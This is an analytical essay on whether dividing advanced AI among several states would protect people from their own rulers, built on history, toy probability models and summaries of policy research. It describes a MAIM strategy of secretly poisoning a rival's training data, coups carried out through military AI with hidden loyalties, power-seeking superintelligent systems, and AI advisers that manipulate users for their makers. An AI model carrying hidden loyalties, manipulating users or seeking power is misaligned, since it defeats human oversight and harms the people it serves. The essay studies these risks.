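Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Congo, which he renamed Zaire, from 1965 to 1997. He stole on a vast scale and kept most of his army too weak and divided to overthrow him. When rebels invaded from Angola in 1977 and 1978, Moroccan, French and Belgian troops helped him repel them. Without such help, a ruler would have needed soldiers willing to fight for him, and might have had to pay them. Mobutu fell only after the Cold War, when his Western backers had lost interest and Rwanda and Uganda supported a new rebellion.

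Boaz Atzili gives this argument a wider historical basis in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors*, where he argues that states became strong partly because neighbours threatened their territory. He calls the post-war rule against conquest and annexation border fixity. Where it has removed the threat, weak states survive without becoming stronger. Van Evera (2012), introducing a discussion of the book, writes that states a neighbour would once have conquered now "survive and fester". Atzili's doctoral thesis compares two cases from before the rule existed, Brandenburg-Prussia from 1640 to 1740 and Argentina from 1810 to 1880, with Lebanon and Congo after independence. He finds that the cases largely support him, though four cases cannot rule out other causes, such as the legacy of colonial rule. In *The Virtues and Vices of Fixed Territorial Ownership*, he calls safe borders a blessing in regions where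 most states are strong.

He writes about weak states and the wars that result from their weakness, not about tyranny. People in a failed state may suffer more from militias than from their president, and a strong state can still deny its people freedom, as Prussia did to its peasants. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that rulers with safe borders have less need to raise taxes and armies, and so less need to win their people's cooperation.

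Unlike a rule against conquest, a balance of power may require states to keep arming, so a state that relies on its own conscripts and taxpayers still needs them in peacetime. Switzerland long defended itself with a citizen militia, and its government could hardly have ignored the men who kept army rifles at home. A ruler protected by a patron or a few nuclear weapons can be just as safe from his neighbours while needing far fewer of his subjects. The fewer subjects a ruler needs for his security, the less a balance of power is likely to restrain him.

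Subjects would not necessarily be better off if their rulers were in more danger. Paraguay fought Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870, when South American borders were far from fixed. Its president, Francisco Solano López, needed every soldier he could find, and by the end he was drafting boys. Estimates of the share of Paraguayans who died range from under a fifth to well over half. As the enemy closed in, López had hundreds of people, including members of his own family, executed on suspicion of plotting against him.

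## What dividing AI power among several states would prevent

Most writers who want several powers to hold advanced AI fear what a sole holder could do to everyone else. But some of their arguments are about protecting states from one another, and others are about protecting humanity's survival if AI systems escape control. Dividing AI power helps a person living under a particular ruler only if it changes what that ruler can do to her.

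*The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. The European Union, India, Japan and others hope to make the AI world multipolar by gaining an edge in chips, energy, data centres or talent. Segal thinks they may never catch up if AI systems start to speed up AI research. He also points out that private firms understand the technology better than the governments that regulate them, so some of the powers in a future balance might be companies.

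### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no state should gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A government that built such a system might use it to dominate its rivals, for instance by finding their nuclear submarines, or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. Either risk gives its rivals a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals could do so.

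A rival might begin by spying on the developers and then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run the cooling or the power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Governments would struggle to defend against these attacks. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one can take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. If every government expects sabotage as soon as it tries to dominate the others, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

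Under MAIM, a state can restrain a rival that has far more chips if it can wreck the rival's training runs. But the weaker state has to notice a dangerous project in time, and the rival has to understand the sabotage as a limited response rather than the start of a war. The proposal therefore includes agreed warnings, data centres far from cities, and inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a rival's code without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push governments towards verification.

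If MAIM works, it protects states from domination, and it protects humanity to the extent that it stops reckless projects. It does little to protect subjects from their own rulers, because it deters only projects that endanger other states. A ruler who uses AI to read his people's messages is not seeking dominance over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that saboteurs spare ordinary services, and a domestic surveillance system running on existing models could easily count as acceptable. They do warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime "unshakable", but in a passage about what a state might do with a monopoly on power.

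The proposal also depends on keeping dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors. That excludes terrorists, but a sadist who wants to keep his throne can respond to threats as rationally as anyone else. MAIM could even protect him, because if democracies sought a decisive lead in AI to free his people, he could treat their project as a bid for dominance and sabotage it. The threat of sabotage would deter liberators as well as conquerors, like the ruler's allies in the earlier example.

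### Defensive technology in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, is more worried about small groups with too much power, whether or not they run a state. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. His alternative is "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described it as a search for technologies that favour defence over attack. Better air filters and more secure software are examples. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that such technologies could spread AI's power across society.

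Protecting individuals is much more central to this proposal than to MAIM. Encryption can hide a person's messages from her own government as well as from a foreign one. But a ruler can ban encryption and keep the best AI for himself. Dividing AI among five governments does not give their citizens a share of it. Technology that favours defence would also make every state harder to invade, including one ruled by a tyrant.

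Buterin is also concerned with how power is divided within organisations. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* reports that he praised Lido, a service that pools Ethereum coins committed by their owners to help run the network. Lido holds about 24 per cent of all such coins, but several dozen operators run it, and the coins' owners can veto its decisions. That veto resembles the power of withdrawal that subjects need against a government. An organisation of Lido's size could have strong rivals without giving the coins' owners such a veto.

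Hendrycks and colleagues agree that technologies which favour defence should spread widely, but they think advanced AI often favours attack. A new pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and power stations and waterworks may run software with known flaws for years. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, giving everyone the strongest AI could kill many of the people it was meant to protect. Buterin's case for wide access is therefore stronger for particular defensive tools than for the most powerful systems.

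### Values that nobody can undo

A single world power could impose its values on everyone and make them permanent. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes a hypothetical Hitler or Stalin who has obedient AI and can copy his mind onto a computer, so that he never has to die. Caplan argued that succession has been a weak point of tyrannies, but this ruler would not need a successor. If he controlled the whole world, no foreign state could overthrow him either. A well-meaning world government might also do lasting damage by making its moral mistakes permanent before anyone had recognised them.

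While several powers remain independent, none of them can make its own values permanent everywhere. People can compare the results of different values and perhaps correct their own. This protects humanity's chance of a good future, but not the people of any particular country, since five powers could each make their own values permanent at home. If all five were tyrannies, their differences might be of little use to anyone. They might also agree to guarantee one another's governments, as Saint-Pierre wanted Europe's kings to do. Each population would then face a permanent ruler whom the other rulers had pledged to keep in power.

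### AI systems that check one another

AI systems may themselves become powerful actors, alongside rulers. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one power-seeking superintelligent AI system or many. They suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. People might also join coalitions of AI systems, as small states join alliances, and so keep some influence even if most of the systems do not share their values.

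Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer than one. They concede that the systems might fight one another for a long time and that humans might die in the fighting. If this were likely enough, taking a chance on a single system could be better.

They also give reasons to doubt that several systems would survive. In their simplest model, the first system wins outright if

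A < L + D,

where A is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, L is its head start over the second system, and D is the time the second system needs to prepare a defence. The time a system takes to become dangerous drops out, because the model assumes it is the same for both. With an average head start of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a head start of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. They think it fairly likely that preparing a defence would take longer than an attack, and that the leader's head start would too. Either would be enough to produce a single winner.

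The thought experiment's argument for many AI systems does not carry over well to rulers. A friendly AI in the thought experiment can help people wherever they live, but a decent government usually cannot do much for the subjects of a malevolent rival, because the rival's strength deters it. The AI systems of different states would not necessarily protect those subjects by checking one another, either. If each system did exactly what its own government wanted, the malevolent ruler's system would help him control his people, while the others guarded their own governments' interests.

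### Amodei's autocratic spheres

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers the objection that people could defend themselves against an autocrat's drones, hackers and propaganda with tools of their own. He replies that they would need AI about as powerful as the autocrat's, so their defense would depend on a balance of power in AI. He is not sure such a balance would last, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader may pull further ahead. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with stronger AI. That country might find its rival's submarines, or it might take over gradually through surveillance and propaganda, without giving anyone a clear occasion for a nuclear response.

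Even if the balance held, he writes, the world could split into "autocratic spheres", as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Several powers could have advanced AI, with none able to overpower the rest, and "each power could still internally repress their own population." He expects that these powers would be very difficult to overthrow, because their subjects would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. He therefore thinks it is important to prevent such autocracy even if it does not lead to one country taking over the world.

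Amodei describes a possibility without giving a probability, and says his essay is not meant to suggest that it is even likely. A possibility is enough to support the narrow claim that a balance of power does not guarantee decent government. His claim about overthrowing rulers needs more support, because it depends on how far AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials who now carry out a ruler's orders. He also runs a company that supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has an interest in how people see this rivalry. He does, however, list AI companies among the actors to worry about.

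Each of his "spheres" might include weaker countries that the AI power controls, as the Soviet Union controlled Hungary in 1956. Only a few of the world's nearly 200 governments might then be able to refuse another government's orders.

Studies of AI and the balance of power can give this problem little attention when they define their subject as relations between states. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, examines how AI may affect deterrence, the sources of national power, and governments' understanding of their rivals. Yet the national security experts interviewed for the paper also feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to conduct pervasive surveillance and suppress dissent.

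### Confining a malevolent ruler to a share

A serious argument for dividing AI power among several states is that it might still limit how many people a malevolent ruler can harm. If he governs one of five equally populous states, four-fifths of humanity live under someone else.

Suppose that N equal powers each govern 1/N of the world's people, and that each has a probability p of having a malevolent ruler. The expected share of people under such rulers, meaning the average over many worlds of this kind, is

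N × (1/N) × p = p.

N cancels out, so the average is the same for one power as for five, but the spread of outcomes around it is very different. The table uses p = 0.1 and assumes that the risks are independent. All probabilities in this discussion are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Number of equal powers | Expected share of people under a malevolent ruler | Chance that everyone is under one | Chance that at least one territory is |
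|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.00000001% | 65% |

With five powers, the chance that all the rulers are malevolent is 0.1^5, or 0.001 per cent. The chance that at least one is malevolent is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Division makes a worldwide tyranny far less likely but a tyranny somewhere far more likely. A person who did not know where she would be born would have a 10 per cent chance of a malevolent ruler however many powers there were.

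Althaus and Baumann do not estimate p, but they discuss what might affect it. They count Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism as malevolent traits, and suspect that people with such traits are overrepresented among leaders, because they tend to crave power and their traits may help them get it. History is an unreliable guide to how common such leaders are, since historians may look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann also say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war between great powers, is fairly weak.

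Real powers would have unequal populations. If each had the same chance of a malevolent ruler, the expected share of people living under one would still be p, but the danger of a near-total tyranny would depend mainly on the largest power. If one power governed three-quarters of the world's people, there would again be at least a 10 per cent chance that they all lived under a malevolent ruler. The smaller powers would still make a complete tyranny unlikely, but they would protect only a minority of people.

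### Shared causes, ruthless leaders and conquest

The argument for confinement assumes that each ruler turns out badly for reasons unrelated to the others, that dividing power does not affect who rises to the top, and that borders stay where they are. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Expected share | Everyone | At least one territory |
|---|---|---|---|
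| One power | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five powers, independent risks | 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five powers, shared causes in a fifth of worlds | 10% | 2% | 35% |
| Five powers, rivalry raises p to 0.15 | 15% | 0.008% | 56% |
| Five powers, a malevolent ruler sometimes conquers the rest | 16% | 8% | 41% |

Rulers in different countries may turn out badly for the same reasons. A depression or a war can bring extremists to power in several countries at once, and one government can sell its surveillance system to another. Several governments might also rely on AI from the same company. In the third row, a shared cause operates in a fifth of the possible worlds and makes either all five rulers malevolent or none of them. A worldwide tyranny is then about 2,000 times as likely as with independent risks, though still only a fifth as likely as with one power. The expected share does not change, because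 each ruler is still as likely to be malevolent as before.

The kind of competition that produces leaders also matters. Althaus and Baumann think that political instability, and revolutions especially, favour ruthless people, since anyone reluctant to murder and betray is at a disadvantage. They suggest that even choosing officials by lot might be better than fierce competition for office, because those chosen would be no more malevolent than the general population. Their argument concerns competition within a state. Rivalry between states might give ruthless people a further advantage, for instance if fear of war led people to prefer brutal leaders, but Althaus and Baumann do not show that it does. In the fourth row, rivalry raises each power's risk by half. The expected share rises too, although it remains very unlikely that everyone would fall under such rulers.

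A world with one power might select even worse leaders, because the winner would rule the whole world and the losers would have nowhere to flee. If the struggle for power raised p to 0.2, five powers at 0.15 would have both a lower expected share of the world under tyranny and a lower risk of worldwide tyranny. Five powers might also include some democracies, which Althaus and Baumann think probably choose more trustworthy leaders. A single power could be a democracy too, but if it were not, there would be no democracy elsewhere.

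Conquest weakens the argument for confinement much more. A malevolent ruler may be more willing than others to make threats and take risks, and less interested in compromise. The last row of the table shows the result if a malevolent ruler conquers all the other powers in a fifth of the worlds that have at least one such ruler. The chance that everyone ends up under a malevolent ruler is then nearly as high as with a single power. If these conquests happened in more than about 24 per cent of those worlds, the chance would be higher than with a single power.

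New technology could suddenly make conquest more likely. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold by 2030. By 2040, navies would have made as much progress as they would have in a century at the old rate, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might no longer be safe. A balance of power that kept a tyrant from conquering other states for one generation might therefore fail to stop his successor.

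The other powers might instead remove the malevolent ruler, as Vietnam removed Pol Pot. If they did so in a fifth of the worlds with such a ruler, and decent governments followed, the expected share would fall from 10 to 8 per cent. But they might not recognise that he was malevolent. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and that President Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

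### What happens over generations

A small risk in each generation adds up over many. Suppose that each power gets a new ruler every generation, that each new ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being malevolent, and that nobody can ever remove a malevolent one. After ten generations, a single power would have a 65 per cent chance of being under permanent malevolent rule. With five powers, the expected share of people under such rule would also be 65 per cent. The chance that all five were under it would be about 12 per cent, but at least one almost certainly would be. As long as no territory could recover, division would delay malevolent rule over all five but not prevent it.

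If bad rule can end, the chance of escaping it greatly affects how long people live under it. Suppose that in each generation a decently governed territory has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a malevolent ruler, and a territory with a malevolent ruler has a 10 per cent chance of escaping. In the long run, people would spend half their time under malevolent rulers. If the chance of escape were 50 per cent, they would spend about a sixth of their time under them.

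Dividing AI power among several states could help subjects most by making recovery from tyranny more likely. Other powers could offer refuge and outside information, which a worldwide tyrant's subjects would not have. But rivalry between states can also make recovery less likely, as foreign support for Mobutu did in Zaire.

### Cruelty that does not depend on the number of subjects

The calculation also assumes that a ruler with a fifth of the world's people does a fifth of the harm he could do with all of them. Suppose instead that the harm is proportional to his share raised to some power a. With N equal states, the expected total harm is then

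N × p × (1/N)^a = p × N^(1 − a),

measured as a fraction of what a malevolent ruler of the whole world would do. If a is 1, the total is 0.1 for any number of powers. If a is 0, so that a tyrant does the same harm whatever the size of his territory, five powers raise the expected total from 0.1 to 0.5, because there are five chances of getting such a ruler. If a is 2, they reduce it to 0.02.

There are reasons to think *a* could be low. Althaus and Baumann warn that advanced technology might let sadists in power cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. If computers could one day run minds that feel pain, a cruel ruler might have many victims without ruling a large population, and a fifth of the world's computing power could be enough to do whatever he wanted.

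There are also reasons to think a could be high. A ruler with rivals has to spend resources on defence that a worldwide ruler could spend on cruelty. A worldwide ruler might also gain control of resources far beyond Earth, which several competing powers might deny to one another. These possibilities are too speculative to support an estimate of a, but they affect the answer more than whether there are five powers or ten.

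Dividing power among several states adds a risk of war that a single established world power would largely avoid. Rival governments can threaten one another's populations, and malevolent rulers may be more willing to carry out those threats. The victims might then include people in well-governed countries, who are assumed to be safe in the simple calculation.

### Total lock-in and total suffering

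Two people who accept all these figures may still disagree about dividing AI power, because they care about different outcomes. Someone may most fear total lock-in, a permanent tyranny with no one left outside it. Althaus and Baumann regard this as an existential catastrophe because it would end any prospect of a more valuable future. This person would value the last free territory far beyond its share of the population, since its people might one day help the others or rebuild after the tyranny fell. She would accept a 41 per cent chance of a tyranny somewhere to reduce the chance of a worldwide one from 10 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

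Someone who counts total suffering gives the same weight to a victim whether or not anyone else is free. Much of the work in this tradition concerns s-risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* defines as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In the simple calculation, the expected share is 10 per cent with one power or with five, so only the complications give her a reason to prefer either. She should favour division if it makes tyrannies shorter, and oppose it if it leads to wars or if a tyrant can do nearly as much harm with a small territory as with a large one.

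Someone who wants to reduce total suffering cannot assume that anything that weakens cruel rulers will do so. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* points out that measures against sadism rarely leave everything else unchanged. For example, sadistic agents might be more likely to destroy their own societies or lose control of the long-term future, so stopping them could leave a much larger civilisation in which more beings might suffer for other reasons. This is a conjecture, and hardly a reason to tolerate sadists in power, but it does mean considering what else dividing AI power would change, including how many states survived and how often they fought.

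A third person might care most that no territory falls under a malevolent ruler. With these figures, she should prefer a single power, which has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding this, compared with 59 per cent for five. But if the single ruler did turn out to be malevolent, no one could escape.

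## Whether a ruler with advanced AI still needs the population

Rivalry between states has restrained rulers at home in four ways. Rulers needed people to fight and pay taxes, lost wealth and skill when people left, governed subjects who knew of better countries, and risked defeat if oppression weakened the state. In each case, the ruler held back because his people were useful or dangerous to him. Advanced AI could make them less useful and less dangerous, and they might then lose these protections as completely in a world with five AI powers as in a world with one.

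In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without a coup or any other sudden event. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions cannot run without human work, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without people. As machines replace people at one task after another, both kinds of influence would fade.

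Governments sometimes support people whose labour they do not need. Democracies, for example, spend large sums on retired people, partly because retired people vote and workers expect to be old themselves one day. But people under a malevolent ruler have no vote that counts and cannot rely on his sympathy, so their usefulness to him may be most of the protection they have.

### Revenue that does not come from people

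For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and governments have relied largely on taxing what workers earn and spend. If AI did most of the work, that income would go to the owners of the AI systems, and governments would have to tax them instead. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, points out that contented, healthy people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a selfish government has a reason to look after them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason.

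Some writers call this prospect the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil. Political scientists call a state that lives on resource income a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Scholars still dispute how much oil is to blame. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

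Income from AI might free a ruler from needing the population more than oil income does. An oil-rich king still needs guards who will obey him, and AI might eventually provide the guards too. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas an oil field stays productive for decades, and only a few countries can make the best chips, so a ruler who lived on AI income might depend heavily on foreign suppliers. They could threaten to cut him off if he mistreated his subjects, though they might prefer to demand something for themselves.

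A ruler with advanced AI might also have to bargain with AI companies, as Francis I did with the merchants of Paris. But people who bargain with a ruler mostly win rights for themselves. A dozen company owners could get secure property and a say in policy while everyone else got nothing. In Hadshar's account, governments might keep holding elections but mostly serve the interests of large AI companies.

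A government could share out the wealth from AI, perhaps by paying everyone a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only make people more dependent on the state. Workers who pay taxes have something the government wants, but people who live on its payments do not, and it can threaten to stop paying them. They might be richer than anyone is now under a decent government, but they would still be in the position of a slave with a kindly master, because the government could become malevolent.

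### Soldiers and police who cannot refuse

Large undertakings have always required many people to cooperate. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A tyranny also depends on people's cooperation, and has to persuade, pay or frighten them to get it.

Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways that relying on human soldiers and police restrains a government. It cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989. Automated police and soldiers would have no relatives among the protesters. Their makers could design them to refuse unlawful orders, but a ruler who controlled their training could have that safeguard removed.

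No government can yet police a country without police officers. Forecasts of when this might become possible vary widely. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, and adds that several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years.

Automated forces could also be dangerous to the ruler. Hadshar describes three routes to a coup. An official might have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company or a spy might give the systems a hidden loyalty that later tests failed to find. Or someone might hack them. A ruler could use the first route to escape legal limits, but someone else could use any of the three to replace him. Coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out, and a small automated force might be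 enough in the same way. A tyrant would no longer fear a mutiny of 100,000 soldiers, but he would have to trust the few people who trained and maintained his machines, who might remove him and might be no better themselves.

The same technology threatens countries that now have decent governments. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the idea that the United States should race China to superintelligence to protect democracy. They argue that if such a system could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the rest of their own country. They take the premise about foreign armies from their opponents without defending it, so their argument is only as strong as that premise.

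However, the premise requires more than a tyrant needs to control his own subjects. Dispersing an unarmed crowd takes far less than defeating another great power, and each of Amodei's evenly matched powers could disperse one.

### What facial recognition has done in China

The best evidence about systems already in use comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what local governments there bought after protests. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with government purchases recorded in nearly three million contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security bodies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one of these, from 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

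When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial recognition for public security rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the study's averages, about 18 more incidents were followed by about 0.7 more contracts, so the response to any one incident was small. A prefecture typically signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

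Something else, such as a city's growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in unrest that local weather could predict. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The estimated effect was larger with this method, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

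Beraja and colleagues also tested whether police purchases of AI reduced unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology helped suppress protest. Police who are good at watching people may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, which would exaggerate the measured effect. But the researchers report that censors have generally left local unrest of this kind alone, and that other sources give very similar counts.

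Public security agencies that bought more of the technology went on to hire fewer police staff, and a larger share of those they hired worked in skilled desk jobs. Machines had begun to replace some of the people the government relied on, but officers still had to make the arrests.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. Many of the products were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression usually reduces a state's economic output, but in this case it funded the development of a valuable technology. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its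 AI industry. Their data end before governments could use language models to read and summarise what people write.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six more recent systems under different governments, including number-plate readers in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use in Xinjiang. Sania and colleagues found that the same features helped authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. For example, governments had pooled administrative records for police use, and the staff responsible for checking a system's output often didn't check it properly.

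That failure matters because an officer restrains a ruler only if she might refuse. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, she is nearly as obedient as a machine. But the study compares systems qualitatively, and Sania and colleagues chose those systems partly because documents about them were public, so it cannot show how much repression any of them caused.

### Leaving and learning from abroad

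AI could make it harder to leave a country. The cameras that find protesters can also find people heading for a border, and software that monitors payments and messages might reveal a planned escape. AI could also make departures matter less to the ruler. Vauban wanted Louis XIV to restore toleration because France had lost sailors and soldiers, and his case would have been much weaker if machines had crewed the ships.

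A ruler who no longer needed people's work might let them leave, which would save those who could find another country to take them. But Brandenburg welcomed French Protestants partly for their skills, and a country with plenty of AI labour would have less use for immigrants, though it might still admit them out of kindness. AI specialists would be an exception, because rival governments would compete for them as long as building the best systems took scarce human talent. A sadistic ruler might want victims, and would then stop people from leaving however little they produced.

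AI could make it easier or harder for people to learn about other countries. Cheap translation could let anyone read the foreign press. But if people got most of their news and advice from government-approved AI assistants, they might hear only what the government wanted them to hear about foreign countries. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, set in the 2030s, two AI companies propose a merger that would give them control of most of the country's computing power. When people ask their AI advisers about the merger, the advisers, built by the same companies, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies learned only slowly to cope with spam and online radicalisation, and forecast that they would also need time to learn to resist skilful propaganda written for each reader. Neither work measures how well such propaganda succeeds under a dictatorship.

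Caplan thought that a totalitarian regime must either expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind. AI might let it avoid both, because an official could learn engineering from an AI tutor instead of spending a year in New York, as Yakovlev did. The regime would have to choose the tutor carefully, because a model trained on the world's books could also teach the official their criticisms of dictatorship.

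### How much automation is enough

The earlier example of a ruler who fears conquest can illustrate, using invented figures, how much automation it might take to end his restraint. Without allies, he gave up repression because he would gain 50 from it but lose 20 at home and an expected 40 through the greater risk of conquest.

Now let *h* be the share of the work behind his income, his police and his army that people still do. Suppose that both costs shrink in proportion as machines take over. He holds back only if

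20*h* + 40*h* > 50,

which means that *h* must be greater than about 0.83. Once machines do more than a sixth of the work, repression is worth his while again. If his rivals were more dangerous, so that repression added three times as much to the risk of conquest, the expected loss would be 120. He would then hold back until machines did about 64 per cent of the work.

A ruler can lose his reason for restraint long before machines do all the work, though more threatening neighbours delay this. In practice, what he loses by mistreating people would probably not shrink evenly as machines take over. If every robot needed a human mechanic, the mechanics could bring the country to a halt even if they did only 2 per cent of the work. But the ruler could satisfy the mechanics and go on mistreating everyone else.

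### Ways AI could weaken a tyrant

A ruler's AI systems might mislead him about public opinion. Frightened people hide their opinions, so a system trained on what they write would learn what they say when they think the police are reading. The officials who run it might also adjust its results to please him, as officials have long done with reports. He could believe he was popular until a revolt began. This is plausible, but a government can watch where people go and whom they meet without knowing what they think. The Chinese police seem to have reduced protest in this way. Bad information might harm a ruler more when he decides whether to start a war than when he wants to disperse a protest.

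A ruler might also lose control of the AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI systems are escaping the reach of law, because nobody can sensibly apply ideas such as intention or punishment to them. His example is AI agents that run on blockchains, can move money for themselves and have no single owner to sue. He thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies, much as even the strictest government cannot keep polluted air from crossing its border.

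Veitch makes a legal argument and offers no evidence about how any autocracy has fared. His argument also applies less well to tyrants than to governments that respect the law, because a tyrant doesn't need to hold a machine legally responsible and can seize the data centre or shut it down. Still, a ruler who had replaced his guards with machines would have few people left to check the machines. If he did lose control, his subjects might be no freer. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a state whose AI systems work to preserve it and treat human beings as a nuisance, and those systems might treat the ruler the same way.

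People who have lost their jobs may become rebellious, since they would have time and a grievance, and many would have little to lose. But they could no longer strike, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could help a government predict unrest and stop it early. Unemployment would threaten a ruler most if it came while he still relied on human police, many of whom would have unemployed relatives.

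Competition between states might still reward open societies. Autocrats have often discouraged invention, because people have less reason to invent when the ruler can take their property. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that this risk could outweigh the benefits they found for Chinese AI companies. They also mention Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments successfully promoted advanced technology because it made them stronger. Hadshar lists ways AI might spread power instead of concentrating it. Several companies might stay close to the frontier and sell capable models to everyone, and AI could make it easier to consult citizens and to see what officials are doing. A ruler could forbid all of this at home, and would suffer for this only if allowing it made freer countries strong enough to threaten him.

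How long openness remains an advantage depends on where new ideas come from. A country that relies on human scientists has to let them read, argue and sometimes be wrong in public. If AI systems did most of the research, they might do it as well for a tyrant as for a democracy, provided the tyrant could build or steal good systems.

### Whether military competition speeds up automation

A state that kept human soldiers, analysts and administrators could fall behind rivals that replaced theirs with AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect competition between states to push them strongly towards automation. They cite MacInnes and others, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Rivalry between states, which once gave rulers a reason to bargain with their people, would then give them a reason to rely on as few people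 as possible.

Competition can also make governments careless. Hadshar thinks armies would normally hesitate to use autonomous weapons without safeguards, but might rush if they feared a rival. Katzke and Futerman observe that a government racing to build superintelligence would work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in who controlled the result.

The speed of technological change matters because people have usually won their rights slowly, as French men won the vote between 1792 and 1848. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can do research would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the old pace, weapons and industry would change as much in under six years as they did in those 56 years, but people would still need as long as ever to organise and learn whom to trust.

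Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back but will race if it expects its rival to. Governments could face a similar choice about whether to automate their armies and police. The figures in this table are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice. The malevolent ruler gets an extra 5 whenever he automates, because he no longer has to worry about what his own soldiers will accept.

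| Choice | Rival keeps human forces | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Decent government keeps human forces | 10 | 0 |
| Decent government automates | 8 | 2 |
| Malevolent ruler keeps human forces | 10 | 0 |
| Malevolent ruler automates | 13 | 7 |

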